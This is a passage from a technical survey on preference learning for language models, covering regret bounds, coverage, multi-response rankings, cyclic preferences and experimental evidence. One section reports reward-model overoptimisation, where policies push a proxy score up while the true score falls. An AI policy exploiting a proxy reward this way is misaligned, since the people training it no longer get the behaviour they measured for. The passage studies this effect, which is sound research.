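with probability at least 1 − δ, where C_act is a coverage coefficient. The published bound has another factor that approaches zero as k grows, which would imply no regret at all under a fixed margin. Repeating the last step of the proof gives a factor that approaches one instead, and the rate in n stays the same.

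The proof splits the prompts into those that have a response with a gap below α, which make up at most a share M(α/α₀)^k, and the rest. On the rest, a wrong choice requires a reward error of at least α, and the share of prompts with such an error is at most proportional to MSE/α². Choosing α to balance the two terms gives the exponent k/(k+2).

This argument treats every mistake as losing the full range of rewards, even when the chosen response is almost as good as the best one. Counting only the actual gap in reward gives a better rate. Mistakes on prompts with gaps of at most α lose at most α each. On prompts with larger gaps, a mistake requires a reward error at least as large as the gap, so the gap is at most the squared error divided by α. The total is of order α^(k+1) + MSE/α, and the best α gives a regret of order MSE^((k+1)/(k+2)).

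Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, place a similar condition on the probability that the best response wins. They argue that people can check such a condition from estimated win rates, unlike an assumption about the reward itself. In terms of k, their regret bound is of order MSE^((k+1)/(k+3)). The next table compares the three rates when the mean squared error shrinks like 1/n, ignoring logarithms.

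| k | Zhan and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Charging each mistake its gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no margin) | no decrease | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) |
| 1 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−2/3) |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−3/5) | n^(−3/4) |
| 6 | n^(−3/4) | n^(−7/9) | n^(−7/8) |
| Infinite | n^(−1) | n^(−1) | n^(−1) |

When k is below 2, Zhan and colleagues' rate is slower than the ordinary 1/√n, so their theorem improves on the ordinary rate only when small gaps are fairly rare. For the neural networks that Luo and colleagues study, the bound on the squared error shrinks no faster than 1/√n, and more slowly when prompts have many features, so their final regret bounds are weaker than they appear in the table.

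Luo and colleagues also tested the effect of ambiguous preferences, using two responses and 16,384 training comparisons. They replaced the true winning probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 in 10% to 80% of the comparisons. Regret on clean test data rose and became more variable as this share grew. The experiment shows that noisy labels increase regret, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the margin, because the altered labels no longer follow the true reward.

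A soft margin doesn't remove the need for coverage either. C_act compares the best response with one drawn uniformly from all possible responses, so the log must cover the alternatives as well as the best response. For the three-response example, Zhan and colleagues' upper limit on C_act is about 3,300.

Even when k is infinite, these theorems give a rate of 1/n, not an exponential one. One reason is that they use only the mean squared error, which limits the chance of a large error less tightly than an exponential tail bound. But no bound that holds for every distribution of prompts can fall faster than 1/n. Suppose one prompt makes up a share 1/n of all prompts, and either of two responses to it could be better by 0.5. About 37% of logs don't contain that prompt. If other prompts reveal nothing about it, every method has a worst-case expected regret of at least 0.37 × 0.25/n, or about 0.09/n,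 even though the margin stays at 0.5.

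## What changes when people rank several responses, compare whole trajectories or have cyclic preferences?

The bounds so far assume that an annotator compares two responses and that the label depends on the difference between their rewards. Real data often don't fit these assumptions. Annotators may rank more than two responses, and in robotics they usually judge long sequences of actions. Preferences can also form cycles, which no reward function can represent.

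### Rankings of several responses

The annotators for InstructGPT ranked K responses to each prompt. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to such data by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of the K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time choosing a response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The probability of the ranking y₁, …, y_K, from best to worst, is therefore

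∏ⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ)) / [exp(r(x, yⱼ)) + … + exp(r(x, y_K))], with j running from 1 to K.

With K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model. In the example where A, B and C have rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, the correct order C, B, A has probability 0.51 × 0.62, or about 0.32.

Maximum likelihood can use this formula directly. InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to every pair. Splitting still recovers the true rewards as the number of rankings grows, because under the Plackett–Luce model any two responses in a ranking follow the Bradley–Terry model, whatever else the ranking contains. But the pairs from one ranking are not independent. If C ranks above B and B above A, then C must rank above A, so the third pair adds no information.

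For linear rewards and n rankings, Zhu and colleagues bound the error of both methods in the same form as their Lemma 3.1, with Σ now averaged over all pairs within each ranking. With Σ invertible and λ = 0, the bounds are, up to constants:

- Splitting into pairs: √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)), with γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB))
- Full likelihood: K² √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)), with γ = e^(−4LB)

For K = 4 and LB = 1, the bound for the full likelihood is about 92 times as large. Zhu and colleagues attribute the bound's dependence on K to a loose analysis. Their Theorem 4.3 shows that when n is large, both estimates have approximately normal errors and the full-likelihood estimate has the smaller variance.

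The theorem gives the variances as matrix formulas, which simplify when every response has its own reward and all K rewards are equal. Let h_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. In this equal-reward case, one ranking gives a full-likelihood fit as much information as 2(K − h_K) independent comparisons between random pairs of the K responses. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives as much information as 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) such comparisons.

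| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in comparisons, full likelihood | Worth in comparisons, splitting | Extra rankings needed with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 6% |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 12% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 14% |

Splitting a ranking into pairs therefore wastes only a little information in this case, but counting the pairs as independent would greatly overstate the amount of data. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs but only about as much information as 12 independent comparisons.

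Zhu and colleagues' simulation fits this pattern. They drew three-dimensional features and true weights from a normal distribution and fitted both methods to between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses. Both methods had less error with more rankings. The full likelihood had the smaller error, by a wider margin with nine responses than with four.

An advantage of splitting a ranking into pairs is that it assumes only that the pairs follow the Bradley–Terry model, not that the whole ranking follows Plackett–Luce. Long rankings are also hard for people to produce, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask for preferences among no more than seven options.

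Longer rankings do not remove the coverage problem. If the logging policy draws each response independently, C still makes up 1% of the ranked responses. Zhu and colleagues' example of a greedy method that fails at every sample size also applies to rankings, because a pair is a ranking of K = 2 responses.

### Two ways to cover a trajectory

In tasks such as robot control, each action affects the situations that follow. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over a horizon of H steps. Annotators compare two trajectories, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to the trajectories' total rewards.

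The density ratio now has two versions. Each is the largest value of a probability under the evaluated policy divided by the same probability under the logging policy. For per-step coverage, C_st, the probability is that of reaching a given state and taking a given action at a given step. For per-trajectory coverage, C_tr, it is that of producing a given whole trajectory.

Suppose there is only one state, and the logging policy goes left or right with equal probability at each of H steps. A policy that always goes left has C_st = 2. But the logging policy produces the all-left trajectory with probability 1/2^H, so C_tr = 2^H, which is about a million when H = 20. If the logging policy went left with probability 1/C, the coefficients would be C and C^H. Zhan and colleagues state the same gap in their Proposition 2, although their printed proof uses a log that never contains the target trajectory,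 which makes C_tr infinite.

Zhan and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that bounding the smaller coefficient, C_st, is not enough in general, even when the total reward is a sum of step rewards. For any C > 1 and H ≥ 2, every method has an expected regret of at least order min{C − 1, 1} on some problem with C_st ≤ C. This bound does not depend on n, so more data cannot bring the regret below it.

The proof compares two problems in which only two time steps affect the reward. In the first problem, going left earns 1 at each of these steps and going right earns 0. In the second, the rewards are reversed. The log contains only the trajectories left–right and right–left. Both earn a total of 1 in both problems, so each label is equally likely to favor either trajectory and the learner can't tell the problems apart. The best policy earns 2 by always going left in the first problem and always going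 right in the second. Any policy's values in the two problems add up to 2, so its regret is at least 1 in one of them. If the two logged trajectories are equally common, C_st is only 2, because the log contains each action half the time at each step.

When people compare whole trajectories, the density ratio in Zhan and colleagues' earlier lower bound for single-policy coverage is C_tr. If the learner must also estimate how actions change the state, FREEHAND's regret bound gains a second term, for which per-step coverage is enough. In their analysis, learning the reward therefore requires coverage of whole trajectories, but learning how actions change the state does not.

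### When per-step coverage is enough

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (June 2026) nevertheless obtains a guarantee from per-step coverage. Its algorithm fits step rewards and a value function to comparisons of whole trajectories, evaluates each candidate policy pessimistically, and then shifts probability towards actions with higher estimated value. Up to logarithms and constants from the comparison model, the leading term of its regret bound is

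H² √(C_st(π⋆)/n).

The two papers disagree because their logs are generated differently. Additivity alone can't explain the disagreement, since both papers' results allow rewards that add up over steps. The 2026 paper assumes that both trajectories in every comparison come from one Markov policy, which chooses each action using only the current step and state. No such policy could produce the log in Zhan and colleagues' example. The example has only one state, so a Markov policy that sometimes goes left and sometimes right at both steps would also produce left–left and right–right, whose total rewards reveal which problem is the true one.

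The one-state case shows why this matters. Let g_h be the error in the fitted reward at step h, after subtracting its average under the logging policy μ. Under a Markov policy, actions at different steps are independent here, so the variance of the total error on logged trajectories is the sum of E_μ[g_h²] over the steps. Errors at different steps may cancel in some trajectories but not in all of them. The change of measure used earlier gives (E_π[g_h])² ≤ C_st E_μ[g_h²] at each step. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared error in the value of π relative to μ is then

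(Σ_h E_π[g_h])² ≤ H Σ_h (E_π[g_h])² ≤ H C_st × (variance of the total error under μ).

The squared error therefore grows by a factor of at most H × C_st. In the 20-step example this factor is 40, compared with a million for C_tr. The paper's Lemma 7 gives the same factor for problems with many states. The paper also requires a value-function class that contains the result of every planning update. A suitable class can meet this condition in the left–right example, so the condition does not explain the difference.

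Pooling data from several sources can violate the Markov assumption. If one model always produces left–right and another always produces right–left, mixing their trajectories gives the log in Zhan and colleagues' proof, even though each model is a Markov policy.

For language models, per-step coverage helps less than the example suggests. If each token is an action, the state is the prompt and all the text so far, so the last state and action determine the whole response. C_st is therefore at least as large as C_tr. The two coefficients differ greatly only when many trajectories pass through the same states.

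Long horizons also make labels less informative. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by up to the horizon H. The bound's constants depend on the inverse slope of the logistic function, which is about 485 million at a difference of 20 for the ordinary logistic function. The paper multiplies the total reward by a fixed sensitivity before applying the logistic function. With a sensitivity of 1/20, the inverse slope with respect to total reward is about 100 at the same difference. Keeping the constants moderate over long horizons therefore requires assuming that annotators respond weakly to each unit of reward.

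Asking annotators to compare two actions in the same state can avoid this wide range. Zhan and colleagues assume that the label depends on the total reward expected after each action if the best policy is followed from then on. Two actions may differ little by this measure, even in a long task. But the annotator must judge long-run consequences, and Zhu and colleagues find it hard to add pessimism in this setting. The comparisons give information about the value of actions under the best policy, but a pessimistic learner needs lower bounds on their value under every candidate policy.

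Learning takes more data when step rewards are hidden. The 2026 paper measures this increase most precisely for logged trajectories that each have a numerical score instead of a preference label. With constant coverage, reaching a regret of ε takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. When the learner sees every step reward, the known lower bound is of order H³/ε². The problem used to prove the matching lower bound has one state per step and two actions, so the extra factor of H comes from combining the rewards into one score.

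### Outcomes that require every step to succeed

Per-step coverage stops being enough when the trajectory's value is not a sum. Suppose each step succeeds or fails, and the trajectory is worth 1 only if every step succeeds. Theorem 5 of the 2026 paper shows that every offline learner with n scored trajectories then has a worst-case expected regret of at least

(1/4)(1 − n × 2^(1−H)),

even with C_st at most 2 and known, deterministic effects of actions. For H = 20, reducing this bound to 1/8 takes 262,144 trajectories.

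A combination lock with two options at each of 20 steps illustrates the difficulty. Random logging opens it about once in a million attempts, and almost all attempts score 0 and rule out only one code each. Preference labels do no better, because the label is random when both attempts fail. If the log recorded whether each step was correct, a single trajectory would reveal the whole code. The same problem can arise with a mathematical proof, which is correct only if every step is, although a good model usually gets individual steps right far more than half the time.

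The paper also gives conditions under which a nonlinear outcome remains learnable, using two coefficients. The first compares the squared differences between two candidates' step rewards with the squared difference between their outcomes, averaged over the log. For two locks with opposite codes, the step rewards differ everywhere, but the outcomes differ on only two of about a million trajectories, so this coefficient is at least 10 million. The second measures how well differences in step rewards are preserved in the values used for planning. If both coefficients are moderate and the learner knows how step rewards combine, the required number of trajectories grows only polynomially with H. The theory also requires the outcome to have a recursive form, so that the learner can plan one step at a time.

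### Preferences that no reward can represent

Suppose three annotators rank the responses X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Each annotator is consistent, but two out of three prefer X to Y, two out of three prefer Y to Z, and two out of three prefer Z to X. No reward function can match all three majorities, because it would have to score X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.

A Bradley–Terry fit to such data still produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on the logging policy. If that policy produces Y 80% of the time and X and Z 10% each, few comparisons pair X with Z. With enough data, the fit ranks X first and predicts that X beats Z about 72% of the time, although annotators prefer Z to X two times out of three. If the logging policy mostly produced Z, the fit would rank Y first.

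To define a good policy without a reward, Huang and colleagues use the minimax winner, a concept from voting theory:

π_MW = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Here P(π beats π′) is the probability that an annotator prefers a response from π to one from π′. In the symmetric cycle, the minimax winner gives each of the three responses a third of the time and wins half of its comparisons against any other policy. If a single reward function explains all preferences, a policy that always gives the highest-reward response is a minimax winner.

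Regret is also undefined without a reward, so Huang and colleagues replace it with the duality gap. The margin of π over π′ is 2P(π beats π′) − 1, and the duality gap is twice the largest margin any policy has over the learned one. The gap is zero for a minimax winner. A policy that always gives X loses to Z by a margin of 1/3, so its gap is 2/3.

### Why covering the winner is no longer enough

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the log covers. Huang and colleagues' Theorem 7.1 shows that this guarantee fails for general preferences. There are two learning problems that share a logging policy, and in each of them a minimax winner has a density ratio of at most 2 relative to that policy. But every method has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 in one of the two problems, however long the log is, even if the learner knows that one of just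 two preference models is correct.

This can happen with just three responses, X, Y and Z. The logging policy produces X and Y half the time each and never produces Z. The table shows how often the first response in each pair wins.

| Pair | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 50% | 50% |
| X against Z | 75% | 0% |
| Y against Z | 0% | 75% |

Always giving X is a minimax winner in Problem 1, since X ties with Y and usually beats Z. The same is true of Y in Problem 2. Both policies have a density ratio of 2. But the log contains only X and Y, and its labels are coin flips in both problems. The learner's best compromise is to give each response a third of the time. Some opponent then beats it by a margin of 1/6, so its duality gap is 1/3 in both problems, and no method can guarantee a smaller expected gap.

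With a reward, the value of X does not depend on Z. If the log lacks data about Z, the learner might not discover that Z is better, but it could still match X. In the game, X's value depends on whether Z beats it, so the log must also contain information about opponents.

Research on games has a stronger condition for this purpose, called unilateral coverage, which requires the log to cover the minimax winner paired with every policy. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) notes that in two-player zero-sum games unilateral coverage supports guarantees, whereas single-policy coverage can be insufficient. If the logging policy in the example gave Z 10% of the time and X and Y 45% each, the density ratio for always giving X would be 2.2, while the unilateral coefficient would be 1/(0.45 × 0.10), or about 22.

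### Self-play and local coverage

Huang and colleagues show that a variant of χ²-preference optimisation works under a weaker condition. The method fits a preference function to the log by least squares, then improves a policy through self-play. In each round, a response's reward is its estimated margin over a response from the current policy. The update raises this reward while penalising distance from the previous policy and from the reference policy, which produced the log. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. Self-play needs extra responses from the reference policy, but no further labels.

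With enough unlabelled responses, Theorem 7.2 bounds the duality gap, up to constants, by the smallest value over C ≥ 1 of

s(C) + C log(|Π||𝓛|/δ)/√n,

where |Π| and |𝓛| are the numbers of candidate policies and preference functions. To define s(C), take the largest margin by which any policy beats the learned one. Then take the largest margin achieved by a policy whose χ² divergence from the reference policy is at most C on every prompt. The difference between the two margins is s(C).

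The local coverage condition requires s(C) to be small for some moderate C. The log need not cover the strongest opponent if it covers another that does almost as well. In the example, the log could omit Z if it contained a fourth response that won and lost against X and Y about as often as Z does. If the log contains neither Z nor such a substitute, s(C) can stay large for every finite C. If the logging policy gave Z 10% of the time, a policy that always gave Z would have a χ² divergence of 4.5 from it, so s(4.5) would be zero.

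If every policy has a χ² divergence of at most C, then s(C) is zero and the bound shrinks like C/√n. Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes a number of comparisons proportional to C²/ε², although Huang and colleagues write C/ε². The theorem also assumes that the preference class contains the true preferences and the policy class contains the solution of every self-play update.

Local coverage is hard to check in advance because s(C) depends on the learned policy and on true preferences about responses that may be missing from the log. Unilateral coverage is similarly hard to check. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls the problem circular, since one must already know the equilibrium to tell whether the data are enough to find it.

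## Do experiments bear the theory out?

Experimenters can't measure regret directly because the true rewards are hidden. Many therefore replace the human labelers with a large reward model and treat its scores as the true rewards.

### What happens when a policy optimises a fitted reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this design to study overoptimisation, in which the true score falls while the fitted score keeps rising. Their source of truth was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. They took pairs of responses from a GPT-3 model and always labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses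 and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score followed

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from results with N up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000.

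Simple noise would not cause this fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score would always raise the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score rises. The proxy's errors must therefore have some other structure. They may be larger among the unusual responses that the proxy rates highest, as the theory of coverage suggests.

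More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, although α and β did not vary in a simple way with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as much data improved it substantially.

A KL penalty did not help much. It made the gold score level off earlier, but policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score with or without it. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

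Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates of methods like DPO, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well. On a medical task in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score rose to 72%. The training reward came from written grading criteria, so overoptimisation can occur without a reward model fitted to too few comparisons.

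### Stronger penalties and fresh responses

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a data set of Reddit posts with summaries. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, and used GPT-4o to judge its summaries against a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
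| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO's collapse at β = 0.005 fits the argument that a KL penalty only weakly restrains the policy. At that β, raising a response's implicit reward by 1 requires making the response e²⁰⁰ times as likely under DPO, but only about 200 times as likely under χPO.

With each method at its best setting, however, the difference is 0.7 points, which is within the standard error. The same β also gives a stronger penalty in χPO, whose policy stayed much closer to the reference. The experiment therefore shows that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β or too many epochs, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO. The theorem for χPO does not cover the number of epochs, because it describes the policy that best fits the loss, however long training takes.

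Song and colleagues used the same task to compare DPO with HyPO, their hybrid method that also uses new, unlabelled responses.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Nobody labelled the new responses, so the gain can't come from extra preference information. The gain supports the explanation that DPO drifts because it computes its penalty only on logged responses. With three runs per method, the evidence is weaker for the smaller model than for the larger one, because the smaller model's gap is less than two standard deviations.

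Song and colleagues note that published win rates for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm, are higher still, though they did not run a fully online method themselves. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labelled comparisons. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

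### How much do more comparisons help?

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit that differs in kind from the regret bounds. Suppose the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A log of n comparisons contains at most 2n responses and no information about any others. The best of 2n draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log 2n), which limits how much any learner can gain. A policy whose KL divergence from the initial policy is at most K can gain at most σ√(2K). The achievable gain therefore grows like the square root of log n or of K, whichever is smaller.

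To test the effect of n, the number of comparisons, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote the responses. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-N sampling reached with N up to 8,192, then fitted curves to these peaks for n between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve in √(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log n, 80.3% for √n and 57.1% for n. On the √(log n) curve, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add only about 9% of what the increase from 600 to 300,000 added.

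This is good evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The curves in √(log n) and log n are almost indistinguishable for the smallest proxy, and log n fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. None of the four curves levels off, so the comparison doesn't include one where the score approaches a ceiling, as a 1/√n regret bound suggests it would.

The design also ties n to the number of prompts and the number of training steps. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest log had two prompts and the largest had 1,000. Each training step used 600 comparisons and the proxies were trained on the data once, so training took one step on the smallest log and 500 on the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training, a possibility that Gao and colleagues checked by repeating epochs.

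Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on a far larger log of 15 million comparisons, which they built from users' votes on StackExchange answers. The models had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. How the test loss changed with more data depended on what the test measured:

- On answers with planted errors or irrelevant content, the loss fell as a power of the amount of data at every model size.
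- On questions with verifiable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily, while the smallest did not improve on any test.
- On subjective preferences, the loss soon stopped falling or even rose, whatever the model size.

The third result illustrates a limit of the bounds, which guarantee accuracy only on comparisons like those in the log. StackExchange voters and chatbot users may have different preferences, and collecting more StackExchange votes can't correct for that.

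In their own data, Wang and colleagues found that the model learned the majority pattern first. Early in training it was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer won, but on only 57% of pairs in which the shorter one won. Accuracy on the latter pairs then rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. This fits the prediction that models misjudge what is rare in the log, although here the rare thing was a type of comparison rather than a particular response.

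Pretraining on these votes also reduced the need for other data. When a 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on about 7,000 comparisons, pretraining raised its accuracy on a test of misleading answers from 78.9% to 86.6%, but with 800,000 comparisons the gain was only from 83.4% to 85.7%. Pretraining on preferences has an effect like shrinking the class of functions to choose from.

Other studies also find that scale helps, but they do not establish how quickly reward models improve with the number of comparisons, n. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that reward models for the PRISM data improved with more comparisons and that the differences between model sizes narrowed. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports a power law in model size and computation, given enough data, so it does not show how performance depends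 on n.

Better reward models do not always produce better policies. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on an accuracy benchmark. When each model chose the best of 16 responses, its benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The researchers then used 17 of the models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Except for reward models that suited the policy badly, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality.

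### When another model wrote the responses

A log from another model may cover the trained policy poorly, and some experiments find a large loss in performance. In *CroCo* (2026), DPO on aya-3B's responses improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points and often not at all. When EuroLLM-9B learned from its own responses, DPO came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings.

But a model does not always learn best from its own responses. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), Mistral-Base, which had no instruction tuning, achieved a clearly higher win rate when trained on responses from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than when trained on its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which already followed instructions well, did better with their own responses.

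Single-policy coverage could explain this. A weak model rarely writes good answers, so its own log covers the best policy poorly, and a stronger model's log may cover it better. A model that already writes good answers gains less from the stronger model's log and is hurt more by the mismatch. However, the experiment can't confirm this explanation, because response quality changed along with the source of the responses.

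Mixing sources of responses may combine their advantages. *AIR* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four pairs per prompt and kept the score gaps within pairs the same across conditions. Pairing one of the model's own responses with one from another model scored 1.38 points higher than using only other models' responses, and 2.56 points higher than using only its own. Such pairs directly compare the policy's current answers with alternatives.

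*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that a model's own responses help mainly on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference in open-ended writing. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the source of the responses as a setting to tune and tries six combinations. In several cases, DPO did better with random pairs of the model's own responses than with the best and worst of six, so how responses are paired can matter even when their source is the same.

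Malik and colleagues found two further kinds of mismatch that hurt PPO. Performance dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts than the policy, which breaks the assumption that prompts come from one distribution. It dropped even more when the reward model started from a different base model than the policy. Density ratios can't explain the second effect, because they don't depend on which network learns the reward, but a coverage measure tied to the reward class might.

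### Does measured coverage predict the loss?

Best-of-N sampling is a rare case in which we can calculate the coverage coefficient exactly, provided that the same policy produced the log and the N candidates. Let u be the share of the logging policy's responses that the proxy scores below a given response. Ignoring ties, best-of-N makes that response Nu^(N−1) times as likely as before. Since u is uniform under the logging policy,

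C(π) = ∫₀¹ (Nu^(N−1))² du = N²/(2N − 1),

or about N/2. At N = 60,000 the coefficient is therefore about 30,000, however long the responses are.

We can compare this with the results of Gao and colleagues, whose log met the condition. The earlier inequality bounds the error in the policy's value by √((C(π) − 1)/2 × MSE), which grows like √N. This bound grows by a factor of 7.7 between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues observed that the proxy's score is roughly linear in d. Combined with their formula for the gold score, this implies that the gap between the two scores grows by a factor of at most 1.7 over the same range. The error does grow as the policy moves away from the log, as the theory predicts, but much more slowly than the bound, because the bound must allow for all of the error falling on the responses that best-of-N selects.

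The KL divergence is easier to measure, but it is a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that KL predicted the gold score well within a single method, but reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N sampling, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) provides a more direct check by comparing the probabilities that models assign to different responses for 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. On average, every initial policy tested gave its own responses higher probability than responses from other sources. This confirms the mismatch that should be harmful according to the theory, but it doesn't measure how much the mismatch reduces reward.

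### Why the bounds are rarely computable for language models

The density ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. If each of 300 tokens multiplies the coverage coefficient by 1.1, the coefficient is about 2.6 trillion.

C(π) is at least exp(KL) by Jensen's inequality, where KL is the policy's divergence from the logging policy. The policy with the lowest KL in Song and colleagues' table has a KL of 27.1, which would make C(π) at least 570 billion if the reference policy had produced the log. With a million candidate reward functions and reward differences of at most 1, the earlier bounds would then require about 27 quadrillion comparisons to guarantee the policy's value to within 0.1. Yet this policy had a higher win rate than the DPO policy, whose KL was 44.9.

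Sampling doesn't give a reliable estimate of C(π) either. Suppose the logarithm of the density ratio is normally distributed over the policy's responses, with a mean of 27. For the probabilities to add up to 1, its variance must be 54, which makes C(π) equal to e⁵⁴, or about 3 × 10²³. The responses that contribute most to this average lie more than seven standard deviations above the mean, so no sample of practical size would contain them. Also, when the logged responses come from other models or from people, their logging probabilities are often unavailable.

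Bounds on the reward model's error have a similar problem. For the smallest proxy and the largest log that Aouad and colleagues used, the finite-class bound on H² exceeds 20,000 when every parameter setting is counted, although H² is at most 1. Counting parameters can also predict the wrong trend with model size. The proxies of Gao and colleagues began to improve after about 2,000 comparisons at every size, and the larger ones then generally improved faster, whereas the parameter count implies that larger models need more data.

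Bounds for linear rewards would be smaller, but they assume fixed features. Aouad and colleagues trained every layer of their proxies, so the features changed with the data. Wang and colleagues saw one such change when their models came to rely less on answer length as training continued. A covariance matrix calculated from the final features describes the log as the trained model represents it, but omits the uncertainty in learning those features.

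The labels often violate the assumptions too. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, and in most of those by Aouad and colleagues, the response with the higher gold score always won. The Bradley–Terry model would produce such labels only if reward differences were infinitely large, which would make the constant κ in the bounds infinite. When Aouad and colleagues instead drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of the labels changed, but the peak score still rose with n in much the same way.

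Human labels deviate in less regular ways. Wang and colleagues note that some annotators prefer short answers and others long ones, and that two people can disagree about which answer is more useful. Even when everyone agrees on the reward, the rule that turns it into a choice is uncertain. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught people a known reward function and compared two such rules. In one, people judge a stretch of behaviour by the reward it collects, and in the other, by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. A learner that assumes the wrong rule can fit the labels closely and still recover the wrong reward.

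## How should comparisons be chosen before they are logged?

The bounds so far take the log as given. Someone still planning data collection can use them to ask which logging policy, or which pairs, would minimize regret for a given number of labels.

A modest change to the logging probabilities can greatly improve the estimate for a rarely logged response. In the example with responses A, B and C, raising C's logging probability from 0.01 to 0.20, and lowering A's to 0.48 and B's to 0.32, cuts the coverage coefficient for always choosing C from 100 to 5. Out of 1,000 comparisons, about 320 now include C, up from 20, and the standard error of C's reward relative to A falls from 0.49 to 0.13. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,700 comparisons instead of 24,000. The greedy method now misses C in about 0.01% of logs, down from 15%. However, the standard error of B's reward relative to A rises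 slightly, from 0.095 to 0.106.

### Optimal design for linear rewards

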